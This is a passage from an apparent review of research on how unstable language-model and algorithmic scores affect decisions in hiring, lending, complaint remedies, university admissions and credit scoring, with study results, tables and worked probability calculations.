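Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined what models do when there is no good reason to prefer either candidate. They took 186 real job advertisements and, like Roy and colleagues, generated résumés that met the requirements, along with variants that had a few more or fewer qualifications. To make equally qualified pairs, they copied a résumé, had a language model reword it, and added names or awards that suggested the candidates' race and gender. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

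The table gives results for six of the nine models. The second column covers pairs of software engineers in which one candidate is better, and the last two cover pairs of equally good candidates.

| Model | Picks the better engineer | Picks one of two equal engineers | Picks one of two equal nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 28% | 54% |
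| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 2% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 5% | 6% |

The stronger models are much better at recognising a tie, but how well they do depends on the job. GPT-5 chose between equal engineers in 2% of pairs and between equal nurses in 16%, so a test on one vacancy does not show how a model will behave on another. A model can also decline to choose too often. Llama 3.3 70B rarely chose between equals, but it declined to choose in 26% of the pairs of engineers in which one was better.

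The equal résumés differed in wording as well as in the signals of race and gender, so the experiment cannot show which of these led a model to choose. When Castleman and colleagues forbade the models to abstain, most favoured some groups over others, generally picking white men least often, while GPT-5 chose the groups at nearly equal rates. Individual choices can be just as arbitrary when the rates are equal, since a model could produce equal rates by always choosing the résumé with the longer summary.

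Knowing that two applicants are tied under the model is useful, but the employer still has to fill the job. It could hold one of the lotteries described earlier or have a recruiter choose between the applicants.

### The wording and format of a résumé

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates in each. Every candidate had a bullet-point résumé and four other versions. One added redundant summary text, one turned the bullets into paragraphs, one had the polished tone of AI-written prose, and one imitated the errors that software makes when it extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected 5 of the 510 résumés because the facts had changed.

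The models scored each résumé separately, so the order of the candidates could not matter. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of two candidates in the same occupation, first using the original résumés and then using another version for both. If s_i and s_j are the scores, the decision is

D(i, j) = sign(s_i − s_j)

which is +1 if candidate i scores higher, −1 if candidate j does, and 0 for a tie. A flip is any change in D. They also measured validity, the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher.

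Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity of the language models, at 78.1%, yet its decisions flipped in 29.6% of comparisons. Mistral-7B had a validity of 64.4% and a flip rate of 41.4%. A model can have both high validity and a high flip rate partly because a flip may correct a mistake as well as cause one.

Many of these flips must be changes into or out of a tie, although Chen and Xiao describe them as reversals. This follows from their results for Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a share r of pairs swap places, τ can be at most 1 − 2r. Llama-3.1-8B's average τ was 0.755, so at most about 12% of pairs swapped places. For Mistral, with a τ of 0.63, the limit is about 19%. An applicant who moves into a tie can still miss out on an interview, but that is less alarming than falling behind someone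 she had ranked above.

Two simple keyword-matching programs flipped in only 4% and 5% of comparisons. These rates make the programs seem more consistent than they are, because Chen and Xiao kept many of the key phrases the programs match on in every version of a résumé. An applicant who described the same skill in different words could lose a match. The programs were also worse at ranking, giving the stronger candidate the higher score in less than half of the pairs. A low flip rate doesn't show that a program ranks well, since one that gave every résumé the same score would never flip.

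The language models in this study have about two to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The paper does not state what temperature it used or report how often a score changed when the résumé did not, so some of the flips may be variation between runs on the same résumé. The results are good evidence that small models can be unstable, but they are a poor estimate of the instability in a screening product built on a large model.

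Small differences in an employer's prompt also changed the results. Developers train chat models to expect messages in a particular format. When Chen and Xiao switched Llama-3.1-8B from plain text to this format, its validity rose from 62.2% to 78.1% and its flip rate fell from 35.7% to 29.6%. The same switch raised validity for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, but it also raised the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%.

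The type of answer the employer asks for can also decide the result. Roy and colleagues asked their four models for both a score out of 100 and a decision to shortlist or reject, then found the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions. That cut-off had a balanced accuracy of 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could pass a résumé under one question and reject it under the other.

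The shortlist question could also hide real differences between candidates. MiniMax-M3's average score for a backend engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that tested only for stability would have missed this problem.

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI self-preferencing in algorithmic hiring*, found that language models consistently favour résumés they wrote themselves. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer could therefore gain an advantage. That advantage would go to the same people at every employer that uses the model, unlike a random flip in the decision.

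### Wording and format in lending

A loan application usually consists of numbers and categories, which have to be converted to text for a language model. Programmers call this conversion serialisation. The same facts can appear as a list of labelled fields, as a string of short statements such as "age is 32, sex is female", or as an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested several such formats with ten open-weight models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States.

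The format changed both how well the models predicted repayment and how differently they treated men and women. No format was best for every model and country. Natural sentences gave one Llama model its best result on the Ghanaian data but did not consistently improve results for other models or countries. When the prompt also included eight worked examples, some formats produced a gap of more than ten percentage points between qualified men and women in Ghana.

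Azime and colleagues report averages and not how many individual decisions changed, but the averages limit what that number could be. If a model is right about 70% of borrowers in one format and 60% in another, at least 10% of its decisions must have changed. As many as 70% could have, because the error rates are 30% and 40%, and every changed decision is wrong in one of the two formats. The same reasoning limits how often Marx and colleagues' competing models can disagree.

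The models also performed poorly at the task. When given labelled fields and no examples, none of them beat a simple logistic regression, and many approved or refused nearly everyone. A model that refuses everyone has no gap in approval rates between men and women, and its decisions stay the same when an application is reworded or reordered, so equal approval rates and consistent decisions are not enough to recommend a system.

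Applications with free text allow more variation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a 52-year-old dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584 who wants to borrow $3,064. With the same financial details, the model approved the loan when the application was in flawless English and refused it when the text contained frequent grammatical errors. One example cannot show how common such reversals are.

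### The same complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how wording affects decisions about US consumers' complaints against banks and other financial companies, rather than decisions about loans. Language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different combinations of age (two levels), education (two), social status (three) and home location (rural, suburban or urban). Other models then decided whether the company should do nothing, take a non-monetary step such as correcting its records, or pay the customer.

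Priest used 2,000 complaints for exploration and wrote down the main hypotheses before testing them once on 1,000 new complaints. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero. GPT-5-mini used its default settings, so its results include some ordinary sampling variation. A third system, Jev, gives a probability for each outcome instead of writing an answer.

The table shows the results for the two GPT models on the new complaints. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

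| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that received money | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Chance that two versions of a complaint get different monetary decisions | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Complaints on which the 36 versions did not all get the same monetary decision | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Chance of different decisions if the content of the complaint made no difference | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| Chance that a version that received money would lose it in another style | 22% | 28% |

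The 3.8% figure is low partly because most complaints received no money in any style. For GPT-4o-mini, half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs, are ones in which the first version gets money and the second does not. The first version gets money in 8.6% of pairs, and the second does not in 22% of those. Someone who won a payment would therefore have had about a one-in-five chance of losing it if the same complaint had been written in another of the 36 styles. The content still clearly mattered, because the disagreement was about a quarter of what it would have been if money had gone to versions at random.

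Priest also checked that the models respond to relevant facts. A model edited 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money or recasting the problem as the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often with the first change than with the second. Across the three systems, such changes had 49 to 387 times the effect of the largest average difference between styles. The small style effects therefore do not come from a general failure to respond to what the complaints say.

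Factual errors introduced by the rewriting seem to explain little of the instability. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, respectively. Both had caught nearly all of the deliberate changes, but they often disagreed about the ordinary rewrites, so the true rate is uncertain. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or that changed a dollar amount, GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement on this sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. However, two models can miss the same error.

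Rerun noise may explain more of the disagreement between styles, some of which would probably have occurred without any rewriting. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini identical texts on different days, still at temperature zero, 2.8% of its decisions changed. That figure counts any change among the three outcomes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.8% for money.

Jev allows a cleaner comparison because small changes in its probabilities are visible even when the most likely outcome stays the same. Priest measured these changes by total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between outcomes to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Scoring the same text twice gave an average distance of 0.021, and reversing the order of the three outcomes in the question gave 0.058. Two rewrites of a complaint by different models were over four times as far apart as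 two runs on the same text, and the distance was almost the same whether they imitated the same kind of person (0.091) or different kinds (0.092).

### Group bias and individual instability

Priest's average differences between groups were small. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, but on the new complaints no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. To see how this can coexist with much more frequent disagreement about individuals, suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lender, and that each application exists in a plain and a formal style:

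| Decision in plain style | Decision in formal style | People |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 440 |
| approve | refuse | 60 |
| refuse | approve | 60 |
| refuse | refuse | 440 |

The lender approves 500 people in either style, so the average effect of style is zero. But 120 people, or 12%, get an answer that depends on it. In general, if a share a of people succeed only in the first style and a share b only in the second, then

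gap = a − b

flip rate = a + b

The gap between two styles is the difference in the share of complainants who get money, and the flip rate is the share whose outcome changes with the style. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but all count toward the flip rate, so the flip rate is never smaller than the gap and can be high even when the gap is zero. If two styles had a gap of 0.4 percentage points and a flip rate of 3.8%, then out of 1,000 complainants, 21 would get money only in the first style and 17 only in the second. A regulator that checked only each style's average would see a difference of four people and miss that the style changed the outcome for 38.

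Group bias and individual instability wrong people differently. Group bias consistently disadvantages the same kind of people, while instability can affect anyone. In Creel and Hellman's view, instability matters most when many firms use the same system.

Roy and colleagues found a similar contrast with names. They made 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names, some with surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. On average, these surnames had no statistically significant effect on scores. But after the researchers removed two qualifications from the résumé for an IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy", whose surname is not. Both had scored 85 with the full résumé. The cut-off that best matched this model's shortlist decisions was 73, so changing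 the name could have changed whether the candidate got an interview. In another case, the difference favoured the protected group: for a senior legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave 78 to "Sneha Yadav" and 55 to "Sneha Jha", whose surname is outside the group.

The researchers picked these examples after the experiment from a very large number of possible comparisons, and part of each difference may be rerun noise. The examples show that large individual differences occur, but not how often. In a parallel test with names associated with racial and ethnic groups in the United States, Nemotron-3-Ultra did show average effects, with 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none.

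Instability can also create the appearance of group bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) explain a mistake from an earlier draft of their own work. They had compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two identical runs, found that the first was about 2.4 times as large, and taken this as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are normally further apart than two random numbers are. With normally distributed noise and no bias at all, the expected ratio is

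E[R_6] / E[R_2] ≈ 2.53σ / 1.13σ ≈ 2.25

where R_k is the range of k independent scores and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Nearly all of the apparent bias was therefore an effect of comparing six groups with two runs. After correcting this, Morla and colleagues still found a group effect in some hiring tests, with names that suggest white men scoring lowest, but it was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs.

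When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of applications, the ratings seemed to shift against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups in that subset had received different applications, and on the applications they shared, the effect of rewording was close to zero. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of tests. They measured how wording affected the average difference between groups, so opposite changes for individuals could have cancelled out.

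Even a real group bias may change from one model version to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and found that racial bias changed direction between older and newer models. An employer that upgrades its model could therefore start to favour a different group without changing its hiring policy.

### Putting every complaint into one style

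If irrelevant wording affects decisions, a natural remedy is to rewrite every application in the same style before the system judges it. Priest tried this on all 36 versions of 500 of the complaints, asking GPT-4o-mini to make each text plain, neutral, polite and chronological without changing the facts. This adds one request per complaint.

For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between education levels fell by 94% and the gap between levels of social status by 87%. The model remained as sensitive to relevant facts as before. But a repeat of the test on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions, and the remedy did not transfer well to Jev, where it reversed the gaps for age and education so that younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

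Standardising did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. On a measure of how much outcomes differ across the 36 versions, GPT-4o-mini's average went from 0.147 to 0.138, a change small enough to be due to chance. Priest suggests that a standardised text is just another paraphrase. Two versions of a complaint can both be polite and chronological but differ in their exact words, and those differences can still change a close decision. The rewrite does remove the part of the wording that members of a group share.

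Priest also had each complaint rewritten in three standard styles and combined the results. Averaging the three outcomes reduced the instability of GPT-4o-mini's scores by 18%, partly because any average of three varies less than a single result. Taking a majority vote on whether to pay tripled the cost and lowered the rate at which two versions got different decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using Jev's probabilities instead of a single answer did not help much either. With a threshold that awarded money as often as GPT-4o-mini did, two versions still got different decisions 3.3% of the time.

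Rewriting also made the complaints less emotional, which can hide distress that may show a customer is vulnerable and needs help. Priest therefore recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and any human reviewer.

### From test files to deployed tools

Language models wrote or rewrote most of the résumés in these studies, often so that two candidates differ in exactly one qualification. This makes it clear which candidate is better, but real candidates rarely differ so neatly. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the models picked the better candidate less often, by nine percentage points on average. Priest started with real complaints, but a language model's versions of them in 36 styles may not match how different people write.

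The models also vary in how relevant they are to current products. Chen and Xiao tested small models, Azime and colleagues used ones that were already old in 2025, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The larger and newer models tested by Castleman and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran recognised equal candidates much more reliably, which is a good reason not to apply a flip rate of 30% or 40% to current products. These results do not show that the problem has gone away, however, because Vohra and Ravikiran did not count how often rewording changed an individual's result, and Roy and colleagues found strong order effects in much larger models than Chen and Xiao's.

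Besides running a model, a deployed tool may extract fields from a PDF, filter applicants by keywords, combine several scores and pass some files to a recruiter, and each step can reduce or increase the effect of wording. In one of Chen and Xiao's models, simulated extraction errors caused more flips than any other change, at 47%, so a tool with a good document reader might do better than the model alone. An employer can test its whole system by submitting reworded copies of past applications along with exact duplicates, which show how much the results change when the wording stays the same.

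Rewording mostly changes close decisions, and experimenters choose how close their test applications are to the cutoff. An employer therefore can't use the flip rate from those tests, even an accurate one, to work out how many real applicants are affected. If most applicants are clearly above or below the cutoff, few will lose an interview because of a phrase. But a phrase may matter more than any other difference between applicants when hundreds of similar people apply for each job.

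## Field studies of scores used on real applicants

An unstable score harms an applicant only if it changes what an employer, lender or university does. A small change in the score can decide the result when a lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, but it may make no difference when a recruiter reads the whole file and only glances at the score. A few studies have examined how scores affected real decisions, and others have tested commercial scores that employers and lenders were already using.

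### Two scores for the same university applicant

The most direct evidence comes from university admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores while applications were rising, and it wanted a model to help its admissions officers decide where to focus.

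Lee and colleagues trained two models of the same type to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were almost equally accurate on past applications. The officers saw each prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 the most likely to be admitted. The models gave different deciles to 73.2% of the applicants and differed most on those in the middle of the range.

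For each application, a random draw determined which model's score the officer saw, and officers did not know which model it came from. The researchers wanted to measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity (AS):

AS = E[Y_i(H_i) − Y_i(L_i)]

Here H_i and L_i are the higher and lower of applicant i's two scores, and Y_i is 1 if the university admits the applicant after showing that score and 0 otherwise. The average covers the 14,305 people whose scores differed. Nobody can observe the same applicant under both scores, so Lee and colleagues compared people who happened to get their higher score with those who happened to get their lower one.

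Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little, if at all, on which score they saw. But officers admitted few people in this group, about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. An effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute effect, but not one that an applicant would care about.

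Lee and colleagues also report no consistent evidence that the effect grows as the gap between the two scores widens. The signs in that part of the analysis are reversed for everyone the first model scored higher, so the table below recalculates the results from the admission rates in the paper.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
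|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 deciles | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 6 deciles | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Among people whose scores differed by two or more deciles, officers admitted about 4.2% with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower. That gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but nobody planned this grouping in advance, and the effect reverses where the scores differed by one decile or by five. The score may have influenced some decisions, although the officers did not follow it mechanically.

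The university applied no cut-off at any stage. It told officers to treat the score as a rough guide, for instance when choosing which files to read early. They read every applicant's essays, recommendation letters and background. A cut-off would have given the choice of model much more influence. The correlation between the two scores was 0.75. If the university had automatically rejected the bottom half, and the underlying scores roughly followed a bell curve, switching models would have changed that first decision for about 22% of applicants.

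It is also unclear how much the officers used the scores. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores influenced decisions. But the models had been trained to predict the university's decisions from the same files, so the rates would have risen even if every officer had ignored the score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have given the scores little weight, or may have relied on them but disregarded small differences between them.

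### When people follow a recommendation

Recruiters may be easier to influence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with the help of AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), language models wrote the résumés, and participants showed little bias without suggestions. Biased recommendations shifted their choices in the same direction, and when the bias was severe, they chose the same candidates as the AI around 90% of the time. Some of those choices would have matched anyway, so the 90% figure doesn't measure the size of the AI's effect.

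The two experiments are compatible because they changed different things. Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would go along with a biased system, while Lee and colleagues tested whether it mattered which of two reasonable scores an officer saw. The settings also differed in ways that could explain the results. The university's officers were experienced, had the authority to disagree, and had long files to read. They also saw a decile rather than a recommended choice. A person comparing two short résumés has much less information to weigh against a recommendation. Neither study varied these features, so these explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet tested them against one another.

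*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, proposes a way to separate some of them. An employer would randomly assign recruiters to work alone, with a prediction, with a prediction and the evidence for it, or with a system that can decline to answer or ask for more information. The researchers would measure the quality of the decisions and how often recruiters deferred to the system for different groups and jobs. The review warns that an interface can anchor people on a score or lead them to spend their time confirming it instead of assessing the evidence.

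*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruitment system that suggests candidates but lets recruiters skip the list and search by hand. Recruiters decide whether to use the suggestions for each job, often based on how difficult the job seems and its industry. An arbitrary ranking would then affect applicants for some vacancies and not others, even within one company.

Evidence from courts and public agencies is similarly mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges remained lenient towards young defendants with high scores. In a randomised trial of a different tool, showing judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm alone would have produced a 20% racial gap in the rate of child welfare investigations,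 but staff reduced the gap to 9%. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode recommended bail conditions to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Human discretion can therefore weaken the effect of an arbitrary score, but it can also add problems of its own. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. The admissions experiment does not show whether a different officer would have admitted the same people, so even if an applicant's result no longer depends on the choice of model, it may still depend on who reads her file.

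### Personality scores and file formats

Some commercial hiring tools produce unstable scores. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a job seeker's personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Humantic AI has named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal has claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use its product. Neither company says how many of these customers use its product for hiring rather than for something else, such as sales.

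The audit used profiles of real job applicants to test assumptions that the vendors themselves make. A vendor that accepts either a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, for example, is treating the two as interchangeable, so the same person should get about the same score from both. Yet both products gave substantially different personality profiles depending on which one they received. Some of that difference could be legitimate, because people leave things out of a LinkedIn profile that they put in a résumé. Crystal also frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text, which is harder to excuse. Laboratory tests of language models have found similar format effects, but this one occurred in a product that employers could buy.

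Psychologists usually measure a test's reliability by the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook standard of 0.80 for comparing groups and, for decisions about individuals, at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. They conclude that neither product is a valid test, because a test must be reliable to be valid. Reliability alone would not make the products valid. In an extreme case they cite, one of them, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, spoke only German or Chinese to an automated phone interview system and still received a score for "English competency".

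The audit covers two products as they were several years ago, and vendors can change their software at any time. Rhea and colleagues could submit files and read the scores, but they could not see whether any employer had rejected an applicant because of a score.

### Different credit scores for the same borrower

In lending, the cut-off is often explicit. Congress had asked the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, whether the credit scores people buy for themselves differ from the ones lenders see. The CFPB's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) gives 620, 680 and 740 as scores a lender might use to separate grades of borrower. At the time, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, generally would not buy one if the borrower's score was under 620.

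The CFPB obtained 200,000 credit files from each of the three national credit bureaus, with five scores for every file. These included a general-purpose score from FICO, the dominant company in the market, a VantageScore from a rival owned by the bureaus, and an "educational" score that the bureaus sold mainly to consumers. Because the scores use different scales, the CFPB converted each one into a percentile. A FICO score of 680, for example, was higher than 38% of consumers' scores.

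The correlations between the scores were generally above 0.90, but even a correlation that high leaves a lot of disagreement. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 14% of people will be in the top half on one score and the bottom half on the other. The CFPB divided borrowers into four grades of credit quality and compared the scores in pairs:

| How the two scores graded the same person | Share of consumers |
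|---|---|
| Same grade | 73–80% |
| One grade apart | 19–24% |
| Two or more grades apart | 1–3% |

Every score for a given person came from the same bureau's file, so the differences come from the scoring formulas rather than from missing or outdated records at another bureau. Choosing between two formulas is less arbitrary than choosing between two seeds, because one formula may predict repayment better or suit a particular kind of loan. But the borrower doesn't make that choice and usually cannot find out in advance which score a lender will use.

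These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the 2012 formulas. They probably also understate how much scores varied at the time. The three bureaus drew their samples separately, so the CFPB could not compare one person's score at Equifax with her score at Experian or TransUnion. It also had no data on lending decisions, so it could not count how many people were refused on one score but would have qualified on another.

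The CFPB found that different scoring formulas gave more similar scores to younger people and to people in poorer areas or areas with large minority populations. It attributed this to their lower average scores, because the formulas agreed more about people below the median. This agreement does not show that credit scores are more reliable for these groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) finds that scores are noisier guides to risk for people with thin files (little credit history).

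Both findings can be true. Suppose a young borrower has had one credit card for a year and missed a single payment because she was in hospital. Every formula gives her a low score, and would do so again tomorrow, because the missed payment is almost the only information in her file. But one missed payment is very little evidence about whether she will repay. A lender would need more information, such as whether she has paid her rent on time.

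### Rejected by every employer

People who apply to different employers may be scored by the same vendor each time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The games are meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and planning ability. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

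For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and 41.8% of applications fell below that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for any employer to read. At the university, by contrast, officers read every file.

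An applicant could play the games only once in 330 days, and pymetrics reused her results whenever she applied to another of its clients. Because the scoring was deterministic, she got identical scores from employers that shared a model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used by more than one company, but few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies. More often, the companies used different models to score the same gameplay.

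Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. To judge whether this is high, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if a person's result at one position had no connection with her result at another. For someone who applies to k positions, the chance of no recommendation would then be

P(0) = (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × ... × (1 − s_k)

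where s_j is the share of applicants whom position j's model recommends. If every position turned away 41.8%, this would give about 3% for four applications and about one in 6,000 for ten. Using each position's actual rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more rejection across the board than the formula predicts, whatever the number of applications. The result for four applications is the sturdier one, since it rests on nearly 36,000 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% of them is about 21 people.

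Some of the extra rejections may not have been arbitrary. Real applicants differ, and someone poorly suited to office work may fail at ten offices even if ten careful recruiters judge her separately. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections matched the formula. They suggest that the excess may therefore come from having one vendor screen everyone. But the earlier study used résumés designed to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants facing separate human recruiters would probably also be rejected everywhere more often than the formula predicts, though perhaps not as often as at pymetrics.

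Because the system was deterministic, the researchers could also test how applicants would have done elsewhere. They had pymetrics score the stored gameplay of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with each of 495 models, and obtained results for 939 of them. All 939 passed at least 52 models, or about 11%, so any who had been rejected everywhere they applied would have passed the models for some other positions. But applicants cannot run the models to find those positions. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions linked to their original choices through other applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of complete rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, it would have taken 10.

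Hedden and Raghavan's objection applies here too, because applicants whom the software recommends may still not be hired. The study counts people who did not get past the software, which matters for the moral argument about exclusion, but it cannot show how many stayed unemployed as a result.

The averages in these records also hide what happens to individuals. Under a US guideline, a group's selection rate can prompt an investigation if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. When all positions were combined, no racial group fell below that line. But Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions and Asian applicants in 5.3%, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions, even though pymetrics had tried to remove group differences from every model before using it.

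### Why different systems fail the same people

An employer could try to avoid this repetition by switching vendors, but the new system might reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and others, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components produce more uniform results. On standard fairness datasets, models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same individuals, and the effect on individuals was generally larger than the effect on groups. Results were mixed when the shared component was a large pretrained model, because the effect depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

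Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial and other deployed systems. They could check the systems' answers against correct ones, which was not possible in the pymetrics study. In several settings, systems tended to fail on the same cases, and improving a model did little to change this. To test whether these cases were simply hard, the researchers separated medical images that two dermatologists both got right from those that one or both got wrong. Human difficulty explained only part of the pattern. None of these systems was used for hiring, but the results suggest that a careful expert would correctly judge some of the people whom every system fails.

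Language models seem to have the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random, uses it to rank the same applicants for the same job description, and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). With language models, around 20% got none. A good part of that 20% may have been poor fits for the job. Still, an applicant whom one model ranks low for a bad reason cannot count on the next employer's model to rank them higher.

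### What researchers could not see

Each kind of study misses something because researchers lack access to it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a study of one employer cannot show whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere. Researchers who send out fictional résumés see the replies but not the software, while auditors who examine a model on its own do not see what happens to real applicants. The pymetrics records make it possible to compare applicants' results across employers, but they do not show how hiring managers used the recommendations, who was hired, or how those people performed.

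The researchers also could not measure the arbitrariness that a seed produces, because pymetrics would have had to retrain its models with a different random set of comparison profiles. The company had provided its data voluntarily, under an agreement that ended in December 2025 and required the researchers to delete the data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that findings like theirs will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and they suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

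The admissions experiment worked because the university computed both scores for everyone, randomised which one officers saw, and recorded the decisions. Employers can run similar trials. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions let researchers randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice of the two. People made the hiring decisions in every case. A firm that can do this could also train its screening model twice and randomise which score its recruiters see.

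## Trials of remedies, and a survey of which ones people accept

A lender that trains its credit model twice will probably find borrowers whom one version approves and the other refuses, and must then decide what to tell them. Researchers have tested two main remedies. One is to train many models and give an automatic answer only when enough of them agree. The other is to treat a disagreement as a sign that at least one model is wrong, check both against fresh data and correct the worse one.

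### Letting many models vote

The simplest way to combine models is a majority vote. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that differ only in their seeds, and 52 of them would refuse a borrower while 48 would approve her. The vote refuses her, and the output is the same as if all 100 had refused, much as greedy decoding would hide a near-tie. If 52% of all the models the training method could produce would refuse her, another set of 100 would vote to approve her about 31% of the time.

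In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues add the option of giving no answer. Their program trains models on bootstrap samples, computes the self-consistency of their predictions for each person, and returns the majority answer only if self-consistency reaches a chosen cut-off. The experiments used a cut-off of 0.75, which requires about 86 models in 100 to agree. A 52–48 split has a self-consistency of 0.50, so the program abstains.

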